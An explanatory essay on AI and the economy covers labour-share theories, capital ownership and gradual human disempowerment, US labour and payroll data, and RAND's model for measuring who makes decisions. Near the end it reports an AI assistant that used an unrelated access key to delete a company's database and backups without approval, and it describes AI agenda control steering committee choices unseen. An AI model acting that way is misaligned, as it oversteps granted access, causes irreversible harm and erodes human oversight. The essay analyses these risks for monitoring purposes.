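In this model, machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human labour only one. The supply of machines can grow, but the supply of labour is fixed. Prices reflect what one more unit is worth. With one unit of each, people spend 9 per cent of their money on labour. With five units of machine-made goods per unit of labour they spend 52 per cent, and with ten they spend 99 per cent. The share rises because people have so many machine-made goods that more of them are worth almost nothing, while more human labour, such as another concert, is still worth having.

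Trammell doesn't expect this to happen. Natural beaches, historical artefacts and clear flight paths would stay scarce, as well as labour. Other spending never satisfies people because they are competing with each other. A country that doubles its army is no safer if its rival does too, and spending on lawyers and advertising works the same way.

Human-made goods also take time to enjoy. Someone who prefers driverless taxis wouldn't take a taxi with a driver even if the ride were free. If machine-made entertainment became good enough, people might likewise turn down free concerts, and then the concerts wouldn't be valuable however scarce they were.

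His most important objection is that people keep inventing things. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have reasoned that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. A thousand years later, people still spend almost none of their money on singers, because there are cars and smartphones to buy. Similarly, only one company can make Coca-Cola, but the original drink's share of US soda sales has fallen from more than half in 1940 to less than a fifth today, as other companies have brought out new drinks.

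Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, disagrees in *What will be scarce?*. He expects spending to move towards a "relational sector", where customers pay partly for the person providing the service. His precedent is agriculture, whose share of American workers fell from about 40 per cent in 1900 to less than 2 per cent now. Food became cheap, but people could eat only so much of it, so they spent the money they saved on other things.

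Imas cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute more than 75 per cent of such shifts to people wanting different things as they get richer, and the rest to changes in relative prices. Those things seem to include restaurants, entertainment and education. The top fifth of US households spend about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, and the gap is much larger in these three categories.

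He also ran an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of a print made by a person, but only 21 per cent to one made by AI. His business example is Starbucks, which tried running its cafes with fewer staff and more automation, decided this was a mistake and is now hiring more baristas per store.

The experiment is good evidence that people value a human origin, but art prints are an easy case, and the result is only weak evidence about the size of a whole sector. Trammell raises a different problem with the spending figures in a comment on the essay. The rich have spent more on human services than the poor since the Dark Ages, but society has become hundreds of times richer and still spends almost nothing on performers.

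Imas thinks performers are the wrong comparison. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he describes a doctor whose remaining job, after AI has taken over the paperwork, is to give patients their diagnosis and support them. Patients might pay for that part of the job alone. Nearly 50 million Americans already work in care, education, hospitality and similar fields.

Imas and Trammell disagree less than they seem to, because Imas accepts that the labour share may fall and denies only that it will reach zero. Both rely on a study by Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer US households buy more labour-intensive goods, but that the labour share has fallen anyway because new technology keeps creating new uses for capital. Hubmer's study supports Trammell's view of the long run, because it follows the same economy over time, while Imas's spending figures compare households at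 a single moment. Imas's view is the better guide to the next decade or two, when sick people will still want human nurses. Imas says the data to settle the question don't exist. To get them, researchers would have to ask customers how much extra they would pay to keep a person involved in each service.

A relational sector also needs customers who can pay. If most income went to a small number of owners, they could hire only so many tutors and nurses. Trammell points out in the interview that the people who never tire of accumulating capital save the most, so in the long run they would own most of the wealth. The economy's labour share would then depend on how much they wanted to spend on other people's work.

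### Who receives the rest

Income that doesn't go to workers goes to owners, and for now the owners are people. Tom Davidson, who writes about AI risk, builds on this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to Kulveit and colleagues. He agrees that people will stop earning wages, but thinks they will keep receiving income from capital, which highly capable AI can invest for them.

If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, competition could push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because companies can quickly build more computers and run more copies. If AI wages stay high anyway, governments can tax them at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people. Davidson concludes that a small number of people may hold most of the economic power, but not that humanity as a whole will lose it.

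Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, had already argued the opposite. Like Duvenaud, he compares humanity to the landed aristocracy, which lost its dominance within one or two hundred years of industrialisation. He gives several reasons why owners fall behind when an economy changes quickly:

- The valuable assets change. Factories overtook farmland, and computing power or AI systems could overtake whatever people own now.
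- Owners can't easily buy a share of everything. Much of the growth happens in new firms, and an index fund holds established ones.
- Newcomers keep some of the gains. A landlord knew what a field would yield and could set the rent to match, but had no idea what a factory on the same field would earn.
- Managers know more than shareholders and have more control over what a company does. AI managers would be faster and harder to follow than human ones.

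Millidge thinks that even small losses add up. If the original owners lose 1 per cent of their remaining share of the economy to newcomers in each round of growth, they are down to half after 69 rounds. He believes that established owners capture less than half of new value. If they lost half of their share each time, they would be below 1 per cent after seven rounds. This calculation is extreme because it assumes that all the economy's wealth can change hands in every round, when much of it stays with its existing owners.

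The comparison has a bigger gap, because the aristocrats lost out to other people. For humanity to lose out in the same way, the gains would have to go to AI systems and stay with them. Davidson sees no reason why competition would cause this. An owner can let an AI make as much money as possible unsupervised and still keep the money. Millidge himself sees little economic incentive to build fully independent AI agents, and thinks they are more likely to come from mistakes, hostile people or gradual increases in autonomy.

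His point about managers doesn't depend on AI owning anything. The pump maker's shareholders could receive larger dividends every year and still have no practical way to change what the company does. Davidson is more convincing about who gets the income, and Millidge about who has control.

Millidge expects most people to live better during the transition, and notes that a minor rich person today probably has a better life than a powerful lord did a few centuries ago. A commenter on the forum version of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* doubts that a peaceful loss of relative power is bad at all, if AI agents deserve a say over the future as human children do.

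### Letting AI systems hold assets

Some legal scholars want AI systems to control property, for reasons unrelated to sharing out wealth. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) starts from the difficulty of assigning blame when a group of AI agents causes harm. Some of the agents may be copies of each other, others may no longer exist, and a court may not know which of them caused the harm or on whose behalf.

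One proposal is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate that traces back to a human owner. The owner would first give a certificate to an AI manager, which could then pass limited permissions on to other AI systems.

An A-corp would own the money and computing power that its AI managers need for their goals, so the managers would have a reason to avoid fines and to keep out AI systems with different goals. Badly run A-corps would lose their resources and disappear.

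This would keep people as the legal owners, as Davidson's argument requires. It would also create companies that survive by holding on to resources and using them for their managers' goals, which is close to what worries Millidge. How much power the owners have depends on whether they can withdraw profits and replace the manager, and those who can do neither are owners only in name.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe what could follow if AI systems kept their earnings. People might grant them this right, perhaps under competitive pressure, or the systems might act through human front men or break the law. If they still respected human property, a human economy and an AI economy would grow side by side, and the AI-owned share of capital would approach 100 per cent. Inequality among people might even fall, because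 the boom would be happening in the AI economy. In this model, income lost to AI systems affects a country's people in the same way as income lost to foreigners, so a country that imports all its AI could face a similar loss even if AI systems owned nothing.

### How fast ownership could shift

Suppose AI systems hold 1 per cent of all capital and people hold 99 per cent. Human-held capital grows by 10 per cent a year, and AI-held capital grows faster. The two are equal after

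t = ln(99) / ln[(1 + AI growth rate) / 1.10] years

| Growth of AI-held capital | Years until AI holds half | Human-held capital by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15% a year | About 103 | About 19,000 times today's |
| 30% a year | About 28 | About 14 times today's |

In the faster case, AI holds 99 per cent after about another 28 years. People grow far richer throughout, so they would see nothing wrong if they judged the situation by their own wealth.

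A smaller starting share for AI would not delay this much. If AI held only 0.1 per cent of capital at first, it would take 41 years to reach half instead of 28. The difference in growth rates matters more, and AI's capital can grow faster even if AI is not the better investor. If both earned 15 per cent a year, and people spent a third of their returns on living while AI reinvested everything, people's capital would grow by 10 per cent a year and AI's by 15.

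Taxes can slow or stop the growth of AI's share of wealth. If AI systems earned 30 per cent a year and reinvested it all, a 50 per cent tax on those returns would cut their growth to 15 per cent and delay parity from 28 years to 103. A tax of two thirds would cut their growth to 10 per cent, the same rate as people's wealth, and hold AI's share at 1 per cent permanently. A lower tax would be enough if people invested the revenue. These calculations support Davidson's view that taxes could be enough, provided that governments can find the assets and keep collecting the tax for decades.

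### Sharing the income among people

Even if people kept all the capital, most would own very little of it. Growiec and colleagues compare Gini coefficients, which run from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. The US figure is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. As wages shrink, the distribution of income would become more like that of capital.

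Wealth might also become more unequal over time. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel draw on the economist Thomas Piketty's point that the rich save more and earn higher returns. For example, the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, which Piketty attributes to better managers and a wider choice of investments.

A universal basic income would pay everyone the same amount, without conditions. The payment alone would leave the gaps between people's incomes as wide as before, so the effect on inequality depends on who funds it. The payment would also have to grow with the economy. If it began at 20 per cent of average income and never changed, 10 per cent annual growth would reduce it to less than 2 per cent of the average within 25 years. Imas says in the interview with Patel that people who depend on a government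 cheque for their basic needs also depend on whoever is in power.

Universal basic capital would give everyone shares instead. Payments would rise automatically with profits, and people would have a property right rather than a benefit. Growiec and colleagues warn that nobody could be allowed to sell the shares, or the rich would soon own them again. Choosing which shares to hand out is also hard. Patel asks what would happen if the fund held shares in Anthropic but an unknown robotics company took over the market, which is a version of Millidge's objection to index funds. Trammell suggests raising money through a broad tax, such as one on consumption, and using it to buy shares, instead of seizing part of whichever company is famous at the time. In May 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered the state to explore universal basic capital, according to ZNetwork's *AI populism could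 redeem the AI transition*.

Taxes on AI software may not raise money for long. In Growiec and colleagues' model, the software eventually becomes so plentiful that its share of income falls almost to zero, and the owners of computers and robots get nearly all of it. A "token tax" on the use of AI models would raise money early on but little later, while a tax on the hardware would continue to raise money.

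If only one country taxes capital, though, owners may move it abroad. Trammell and Patel therefore want a progressive tax on capital everywhere, which they call "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality (quoted in Albrecht 2026, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*). Basic capital would avoid some of this problem because it spreads ownership without heavy taxes on returns, but it would also work better if countries coordinated. One proposal is to base each company's contribution on its sales within the country, so that moving its headquarters wouldn't reduce what it owes.

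## Reading the economic data

In Korinek and Suh's model, the labour share starts to fall as soon as machines take over tasks, while wages are still rising, so it is a natural first place to look for displacement. The American labour share is now at a record low, but it had been falling for two decades before chatbots went on sale, and AI is only one of several explanations for the latest drop. Figures on employment, automation and AI revenue help narrow down the explanations, although none measures displacement directly.

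### The labour share

Workers in American businesses received 52.7 per cent of the value of what those businesses produced in the third quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The Bureau calculates the share by dividing compensation (wages and benefits) by the current-dollar output of the nonfarm business sector, which excludes farms, government and non-profits. The share was 63.9 per cent in the first quarter of 2000, 53.7 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and 52.8 per cent in the second, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026).

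Workers' share of output falls when an hour's pay grows more slowly than the value of an hour's output. In the year to the third quarter, hourly pay rose 4.2 per cent, or 0.7 per cent after inflation, while output per hour rose 2.4 per cent. Workers could buy slightly more than a year earlier but received a smaller share of what they produced. This pattern matches the early phase of automation in the model, but it also appears when pay lags behind productivity for other reasons, such as workers' weak bargaining power.

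Productivity in the whole sector rose 2.4 per cent over the year, close to the average of 2.2 per cent since 1947, so its growth could be explained without AI. Nonfinancial corporations had a larger rise in output per hour, of 5.0 per cent. Their profit per unit of output rose 18.7 per cent, while their labour cost per unit fell slightly. Figures for a single quarter are a poor guide to these trends. The Bureau first estimated that business productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter, then raised the figure to 4.9 per cent about a month later.

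The Commerce Department's separate measure stood at 49.6 per cent in the same quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). It divides employees' compensation by gross domestic income, the total income the economy generates. It therefore includes government, where most income is pay, and housing, where most is rent.

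The Commerce measure also counts only employees' pay, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own work. If a publisher dismissed a translator and hired her back as a freelancer for the same hours, the Commerce share would fall and the Bureau's would barely move. The levels of the two measures are not comparable, but both have been falling.

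### How much of the fall came before AI

The Commerce measure has the longer history. FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income* (2025), a table from the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives annual figures up to 2024, and Daily Tidings' *Oregon Paychecks Fall Behind* gives the figure for early 2026.

| Period | Employees' share of gross domestic income |
| --- | --- |
| 1929 | 49.5% |
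| 1970 (the peak) | 58.4% |
| 2000 | 56.6% |
| 2022 | 51.7% |
| 2024 | 51.9% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 51.0% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 49.6% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so generative AI can explain almost none of the fall in the labour share up to that year. About three quarters of the fall since 1970 (6.7 of 8.8 percentage points) had happened by then, as had 70 per cent of the fall since 2000. GDN Online names weaker unions and globalisation among the causes of the long decline. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Barr, a Federal Reserve official, dates the start of the decline to 2001 on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure.

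The rest of the fall is recent. The share rose slightly between 2022 and 2024, while hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots, and then fell 1.4 points in two quarters of 2026. Companies adopt new technology gradually, so anyone who blames AI has to explain why so much of the fall came at once. AI may have become good enough to replace workers only recently, or something else may have affected prices, taxes or profits.

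### Taking taxes out of the figures

Joel Prakken, formerly chief US economist at S&P Global, examines the tax explanation in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026). He expects AI to reduce the labour share eventually. AI agents are close substitutes for some workers and are rapidly getting cheaper, so he expects companies to buy so many more of them that capital's share of income rises despite the lower prices. But he finds no AI-driven decline in the labour share between the release of ChatGPT and the first quarter of 2026.

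His result depends on a correction for taxes on production and imports. Suppose an importer adds $100 of value to the goods it sells and pays its staff $55, a labour share of 55 per cent. If the government imposes a $5 duty and the importer passes it on to customers, the official figures count the duty as part of the value of output, which rises to $105. The labour share drops to 52.4 per cent, even though workers and owners still split the same $100 in the same way. US customs duties have risen sharply, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't remove them from output when it calculates the labour share.

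The correction is sound, but a new duty lowers the share only once, so duties would have to keep rising for the share to keep falling. Prakken's data also end just before the share fell another full point on the Bureau's measure.

Corporate profits rose by $384 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $206 billion in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Together these increases equal about 1.8 per cent of an economy of roughly $33 trillion. More of the economy's income went to owners in mid-2026, and tariffs alone probably can't explain this shift, because customs duties go to the government and do not count as profit.

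Those profits need not come from replacing workers, however. A chip designer that sells processors to data centres at a high mark-up earns large profits with a small staff. An AI investment boom could therefore lower the labour share before AI replaced any workers.

Economists already disagreed in January 2026 about why the labour share had fallen to 53.8 per cent, then a record low. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S workers just took home their smallest share of capital since 1947*, quotes a labour economist who blames automation. Morgan Stanley's economists suggested that the productivity surge was cyclical, or left over from the pandemic, when companies learned to produce more with less. Oxford Economics suspected that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs caused by overhiring. A single figure for the whole economy is not enough to identify the cause, but data on particular jobs can narrow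 down the possibilities.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Overall employment shows no sign of mass displacement. *Workers' Share Of U.S. Income Hits 1929 Low* (Prior, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026 but that unemployment was only 4.0 per cent. The rate is low partly because some people stopped looking for work, so it is less reassuring than it looks.

The best-known evidence of displacement comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at companies that use the payroll firm ADP. It includes only companies that appear in the data throughout January 2021 to June 2026, so that changes in ADP's client list don't distort the trend. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, and compares how employment in each group has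 changed since November 2022.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by 10 per cent in the three less exposed groups. If both started at 100, exposed employment is now 89, which is 19 per cent below the 110 it would have reached by keeping pace. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 per cent. Almost half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that 19 per cent of these young people lost their jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

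The gap opened because companies hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed occupations did not become more likely to leave or lose their jobs, so a count of layoffs would not have shown the change. Someone who never gets a first job in accounting doesn't appear in any record as a displaced accountant. The pattern also fits Kulveit and colleagues' worry about falling investment in human skills.

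Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures, than knowledge people gain through practice. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. Base pay has changed much less than employment, although the payroll data exclude bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay in some of the jobs most exposed to AI.

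The strongest sign that AI is involved is the link between employment and how people use AI. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the AI. When researchers account for both kinds of use and overall use together, occupations where users hand over more tasks have had clearly weaker employment growth among young workers, by about 10 percentage points per standard deviation. Among workers over 40, growth has been slightly stronger in occupations where users work with the AI more. Higher interest rates or worse schooling during the pandemic would not obviously produce this pattern. The decline is also steepest in the states where people use Claude most.

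### How far to trust the payroll evidence

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is the cause. One difficulty is that exposed jobs tend to be graduate jobs. When they compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from 18 points to 9. This adjustment removes part of the effect they are trying to measure if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, but the smaller figure is closer to the truth if graduates are struggling for some other reason.

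Timing also makes the data hard to interpret. Occupations exposed to AI boomed early in the pandemic, rising 13 points relative to the least exposed, and have since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom. The other 17 or so came after late 2022 and took exposed jobs well below their pre-pandemic level, so a return to normal would not explain them.

Lambert and Schindler's *The Broken Ladder* (2026) is the most direct challenge to the link between AI exposure and employment. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, they found that the link becomes much weaker after accounting for remote work. Remote work could give companies less reason to hire beginners if beginners learn less when their colleagues are at home. The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because many jobs that can be done from home are also jobs that AI can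 help with.

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to the payroll data, however, AI exposure still predicted that fewer new hires would be young. The gap also appears among jobs that people can't do from home, which include exposed occupations such as bank tellers and receptionists. Remote work therefore probably explains at most part of the decline, although the two datasets still disagree.

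National surveys raise a bigger doubt about the size of the effect. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, which is small enough to be due to chance. The two sources match closely in professional, information and financial services, with gaps of more than 20 points in both. They differ mostly in education, health care and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. The effect in white-collar offices looks real, but the 19 per cent figure probably overstates the effect on young workers nationally.

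More recent data complicate the trend. Richardson, in *Canaries Dashboard*, reports that employment in highly exposed occupations grew 0.1 per cent in the year to July 2026, against 1.1 per cent in the least exposed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, updated in October 2026, allows a comparison for young men and women separately:

| Workers aged 22–25 | Most exposed fifth of occupations | Least exposed fifth | Gap |
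| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women, yearly average since November 2022 | −4.5% | +1.3% | 5.8 points |
| Women, past year | −5.4% | −3.6% | 1.8 points |
| Men, yearly average since November 2022 | −2.5% | +2.7% | 5.2 points |
| Men, past year | −3.1% | +1.1% | 4.2 points |

Jobs exposed to AI shrank faster in the past year than before, but the least exposed jobs also did worse, and for women they did much worse. A general slowdown in hiring explains this better than more displacement by AI does.

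### What AI can do, and how people use it

Benchmarks measure whether AI could do the work, not whether employers have handed it over. GDPval, a test from OpenAI, gives models tasks from 44 occupations, and professionals compare the results with an expert's work without knowing which is which. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that in 2025 the best systems' work matched or beat the expert's nearly half the time. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses whole freelance projects, such as an animated video or a set of architectural drawings. When it appeared in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of them to a standard a client would accept. AI agents have improved a great deal since these results.

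The two scores were so far apart partly because a GDPval task comes with clear instructions and ends with one document, while a freelance project has many parts and fails if any important part fails. Most jobs contain both kinds of work.

A simple calculation shows why benchmark scores and employment can move at different speeds. Say a task takes a person eight hours, checking an AI's attempt takes one hour, and a failed attempt is useless. If the AI succeeds with probability p, the expected time is

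1 + (1 − p) × 8 hours

If a task takes a person 8 hours and checking the AI's attempt takes 1 hour, trying the AI first takes 8.8 hours on average at a success rate of 2.5 per cent, and 5 hours at 50 per cent. The break-even success rate is 12.5 per cent, the checking time divided by the task time. An employer would have no reason to use AI below that rate and a growing reason above it, so steady progress on a benchmark could leave hiring unchanged for years and then affect it quickly. Employers who stop checking would break even sooner but would make more mistakes.

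The Anthropic Economic Index measures how people actually use Claude. In its first release, in February 2025, people worked with Claude in 57 per cent of conversations and handed over the task in 43 per cent. Businesses that connect Claude to their own software were handing over the task in 77 per cent of their use by September 2025. The difference matters because a company that builds AI into its software usually wants a process that runs without an employee.

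These percentages describe conversations, and Claude classifies them. The hypothetical programmer whose AI writes all her code still has her job and decides what to build, but her conversations would count almost entirely towards automation. A shift towards automation is therefore an early sign of displacement only if employment in the same occupations also falls. The payroll study checks for this, and its result for young workers holds up in the pooled releases from September 2025 to April 2026. The link between working together and rising employment is less consistent.

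### Why GDP has no line for AI

No statistical agency publishes the share of GDP that AI produces. National accounts don't record whether a person or a machine did the work, and the Peterson Institute's estimate covers only the AI sector.

Dividing the credit between humans and AI would be difficult even with perfect records. Suppose a lawyer charges $1,000 for a contract after an AI writes 90 per cent of the text for $2. AI's share of the fee would be 0.2 per cent if credit is divided by cost, and 90 per cent if it is divided by amount of text. Both methods are defensible, yet their results differ by a factor of 450. It is also defensible to give the lawyer most of the credit because the client may have paid mainly for the lawyer's promise that the contract would hold up in court.

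AI companies' revenue is easier to find. According to Prior, OpenAI's was running at about $50 billion a year in November 2026, which equals 0.15 per cent of US GDP. Even this comparison is loose, because some of the revenue comes from other countries and much of it pays for computing power that cloud companies also report as revenue. Adding up the sales of both would count the same money twice, whereas GDP counts only the value that each company adds.

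The larger problem is that AI's prices fall, so its revenue can fall even as it displaces more work. If AI takes over bookkeeping that would have taken people a million hours at $40 an hour, and charges $4 for each hour's worth of work, its revenue is $4 million and the displaced work is worth $40 million in wages. If the price drops to $1 the next year and AI takes over three million hours' worth, its revenue falls to $3 million while the value of the displaced work triples to $120 million.

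Revenue alone cannot establish how much human work AI has displaced. OpenAI's revenue hardly changed between September and November, but its AI may have done more work. If customers paid a tenth of what human workers would have charged, $50 billion would buy work worth $500 billion, or 1.5 per cent of US GDP. If they paid a hundredth, it would buy work worth 15 per cent. Both figures are upper limits on displacement, because customers also use AI for things they would never have paid a person to do. To estimate displacement from revenue, researchers would need to know the price of AI relative to labour in each kind of work, and how much of that work people used to do.

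### Telling displacement from other causes

Because each indicator has several possible explanations, the useful evidence is in how they move together. Displacement by AI should lower the labour share even after removing taxes, raise output per hour and reduce employment in exposed occupations compared with others. Other causes would leave a different pattern:

| Cause | Labour share | Output per hour | Employment |
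| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI replaces workers | Falls, even without taxes in the figures | Rises most where companies automate | Falls in exposed occupations, eventually at all ages |
| Higher customs duties | Falls once, and not at all without taxes in the figures | Changes little | Has no particular link to AI exposure |
| An ordinary recession | Often rises at first, because profits fall faster than pay | Stalls or becomes erratic | Falls widely, including in construction and factories |
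| Boom in AI investment | Falls, with profits concentrated in chips and computing | Rises in a few industries | Holds steady or grows, including in construction |

The Commerce figures support the entry for recessions. The share rose from 54.6 to 55.3 per cent between 2007 and 2008, and from 53.3 to 54.6 per cent between 2019 and 2020. A falling share is therefore poor evidence of a recession, and a rising share during a future recession would not show that AI had stopped replacing people.

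The figures for late 2026 don't match any single row. The labour share has fallen, profits have surged and hours worked have barely grown, as we would expect if AI were displacing workers. But unemployment is low, experienced workers in exposed jobs are doing as well as others, and the rise in profits could come largely from the investment boom. The evidence that AI is displacing young white-collar workers is fairly good, but the evidence that displacement has lowered the labour share is much weaker.

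By a rough calculation, the gap in young workers' employment growth can explain only a small part of the fall in the Commerce share. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 per cent of the payroll sample in November 2022, and about 57 per cent of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations, so young workers in those occupations held about 4.2 per cent of all jobs. The 21-point gap in employment growth therefore amounts to about 0.9 per cent of jobs. Even if AI caused the entire gap, these workers earned average pay, and none of them found other work, the lost pay would lower the Commerce share by less than half a point, compared with its actual fall of 2.1 points since 2022.

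The result would be very different if the gap spread to older workers. The two most exposed groups of occupations account for about 66 per cent of all jobs in the sample, so a shortfall of only 5 per cent in those occupations, across workers of all ages, would remove 3.3 per cent of jobs. On the same assumptions, that would lower the labour share by about 1.7 percentage points.

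## Measuring who makes the decisions

A company can hand most of its decisions to AI without dismissing anyone, and neither its payroll nor the labour share would show the change. Moon and Boudreaux, a mathematician and a policy researcher at the American research organisation RAND, propose measuring decisions directly by asking whose agreement is enough to settle them. They want to protect what they call collective human agency. *When the Machine Decides* (2026), a Washington Stand opinion article about their report, describes this roughly as people's ability to make important choices together about their resources, institutions and society.

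### Decisive coalitions

Moon and Boudreaux take their model from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if removing any one member would end that power.

In a hypothetical committee of five that awards research grants by majority vote, any three members can decide a grant, so each of the ten possible trios is a minimal coalition. A group of four can also decide a grant, but it isn't minimal because it would still have a majority if any one member left.

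The model has three metrics. The distribution of decisive coalitions describes which groups have the power to decide, minimal size is how many members have to agree, and composition is how many of those members are human. Suppose the committee replaces its members with AI systems one at a time:

| AI members | Trios with 3 humans | Trios with 2 humans | Trios with 1 human | Trios with no humans |
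| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI members, the humans can still decide alone, but only if all three agree, while the AI systems need the support of just one human. With a third AI member, the AI systems can decide alone and the two remaining humans can't.

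The committee loses human members at a steady rate, but it loses all-human coalitions much faster at first. When the first AI member takes one of the five seats, only four of the ten possible trios remain all human. Moon and Boudreaux intend the metrics to detect accelerations like this, which a count of seats would miss.

The table treats each AI system as a separate voter, which is misleading if the systems are copies of one model. Suppose that on a committee of five, the two AI members always vote the same way and the three humans each vote yes or no at random. The AI side wins unless all three humans oppose it, so it wins 87.5 per cent of the time. If all five members voted independently and at random, each would be on the winning side only about 69 per cent of the time.

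### Removing people and adding AI

Moon and Boudreaux describe three mechanisms by which AI can reduce human agency. One is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in a decision. If the committee drops two of its five human members because an AI system now does their reading, any two of the remaining three can award a grant. Every coalition is still all human, so the composition looks perfect, but the minimal size of a coalition that can award a grant has fallen from three people to two.

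AI enfranchisement, the mechanism in the table, means that AI systems join the group that makes decisions. They can do this without having a formal vote. If a bank grants a loan only when both a loan officer and an AI system approve it, the AI belongs to every coalition that can grant a loan.

The remaining mechanism is AI agenda control, in which people still choose but an AI system controls which options reach them.

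Moon and Boudreaux describe a formal end state for the erosion, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The grants committee would reach it by letting one AI system settle everything. Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how far a group is from this state, because they think people may not be able to recover their power once the group reaches it.

The number of minimal coalitions is a poor guide on its own, though. A human dictator also forms a single minimal coalition, and so does a five-person committee that requires unanimity. The count can also miss a loss of human members that composition shows immediately. Every row of the table has ten minimal coalitions, including the row where all five members are AI systems, so the committee could lose all its human members without getting any closer to the formal end state.

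### How an all-human committee can lose control

Now suppose all five committee members are human and they have ten applications for a single grant. An AI system reads all the applications and sends the committee a shortlist of two. The members would agree on how to rank the ten if they read them, and they always fund the better of the two they see.

When the AI shortlists two applications, it can get any application funded by pairing it with a worse one, except the application the committee would rank last. If it shortlists five out of ten, it can secure the grant for any of the committee's top six. In general, with n applications and a shortlist of k, the AI can choose among n − k + 1 winners, so it loses all influence only when the committee sees every application.

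If researchers looked only at the final vote, they would find the same ten minimal coalitions of three humans as before. The AI appears in the metrics only if they count the shortlist as part of the decision. Each minimal coalition then consists of three humans and the AI. This gives the AI a veto, because even all five members together can't fund an application that it left off the shortlist and they never saw.

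In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms because people don't know about the options the AI excluded. This can happen without the AI having a hidden aim. For example, a system that looks for applications resembling past winners would tend to drop unusual ones, and the committee might conclude that nobody sends in unusual ideas any more.

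One way to measure agenda control would be to mix some of the applications the AI rejected into the shortlist at random, unmarked. If the committee often preferred them, the AI would be deciding more than the vote suggests. Giving members the right to call up any application also helps, but only if they use it. They might do so with ten applications, but with five thousand they would need some other way to find the ones worth reading.

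### From the model to an audit

Moon and Boudreaux note that AI developers already evaluate their models' capabilities, safety and alignment, but not their effects on who makes decisions. They recommend benchmarks for these effects, and RAND is developing "agency audits" that governments, companies and researchers could use whenever a new model comes out. An audit of the model alone would reveal little, because the results would depend heavily on the setting. The same model could draw up a committee's shortlist at one foundation and only correct spelling at another. It would be more useful to test several models in the same realistic committee and compare what the human members could still change.

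For organisations that already use AI, Boudreaux suggests watching three trends: how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how much the AI has authority over.

Time is the easiest of these to measure. A reviewer who has to approve 400 insurance claims in an eight-hour day has an average of 72 seconds for each. If reading a claim properly takes five minutes, the reviewer can read at most 96 of them, or 24 per cent, even without a break. The time available puts an upper limit on how much checking is possible, but it doesn't prove that anyone is checking. Simple claims may also need only seconds.

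The scope of an AI system's authority includes how many kinds of task it handles, how much money it can spend and whether anyone can undo its actions. In practice, this scope may be much broader than the system's owner intended. The Washington Stand reports that in April 2026, an AI assistant at the software company PocketOS ran into a login error, found an access key in an unrelated file and deleted the company's database along with its backups. This took nine seconds. Nobody had to approve any step and the assistant never asked, so the override rate for the incident was zero. The company eventually got the data back.

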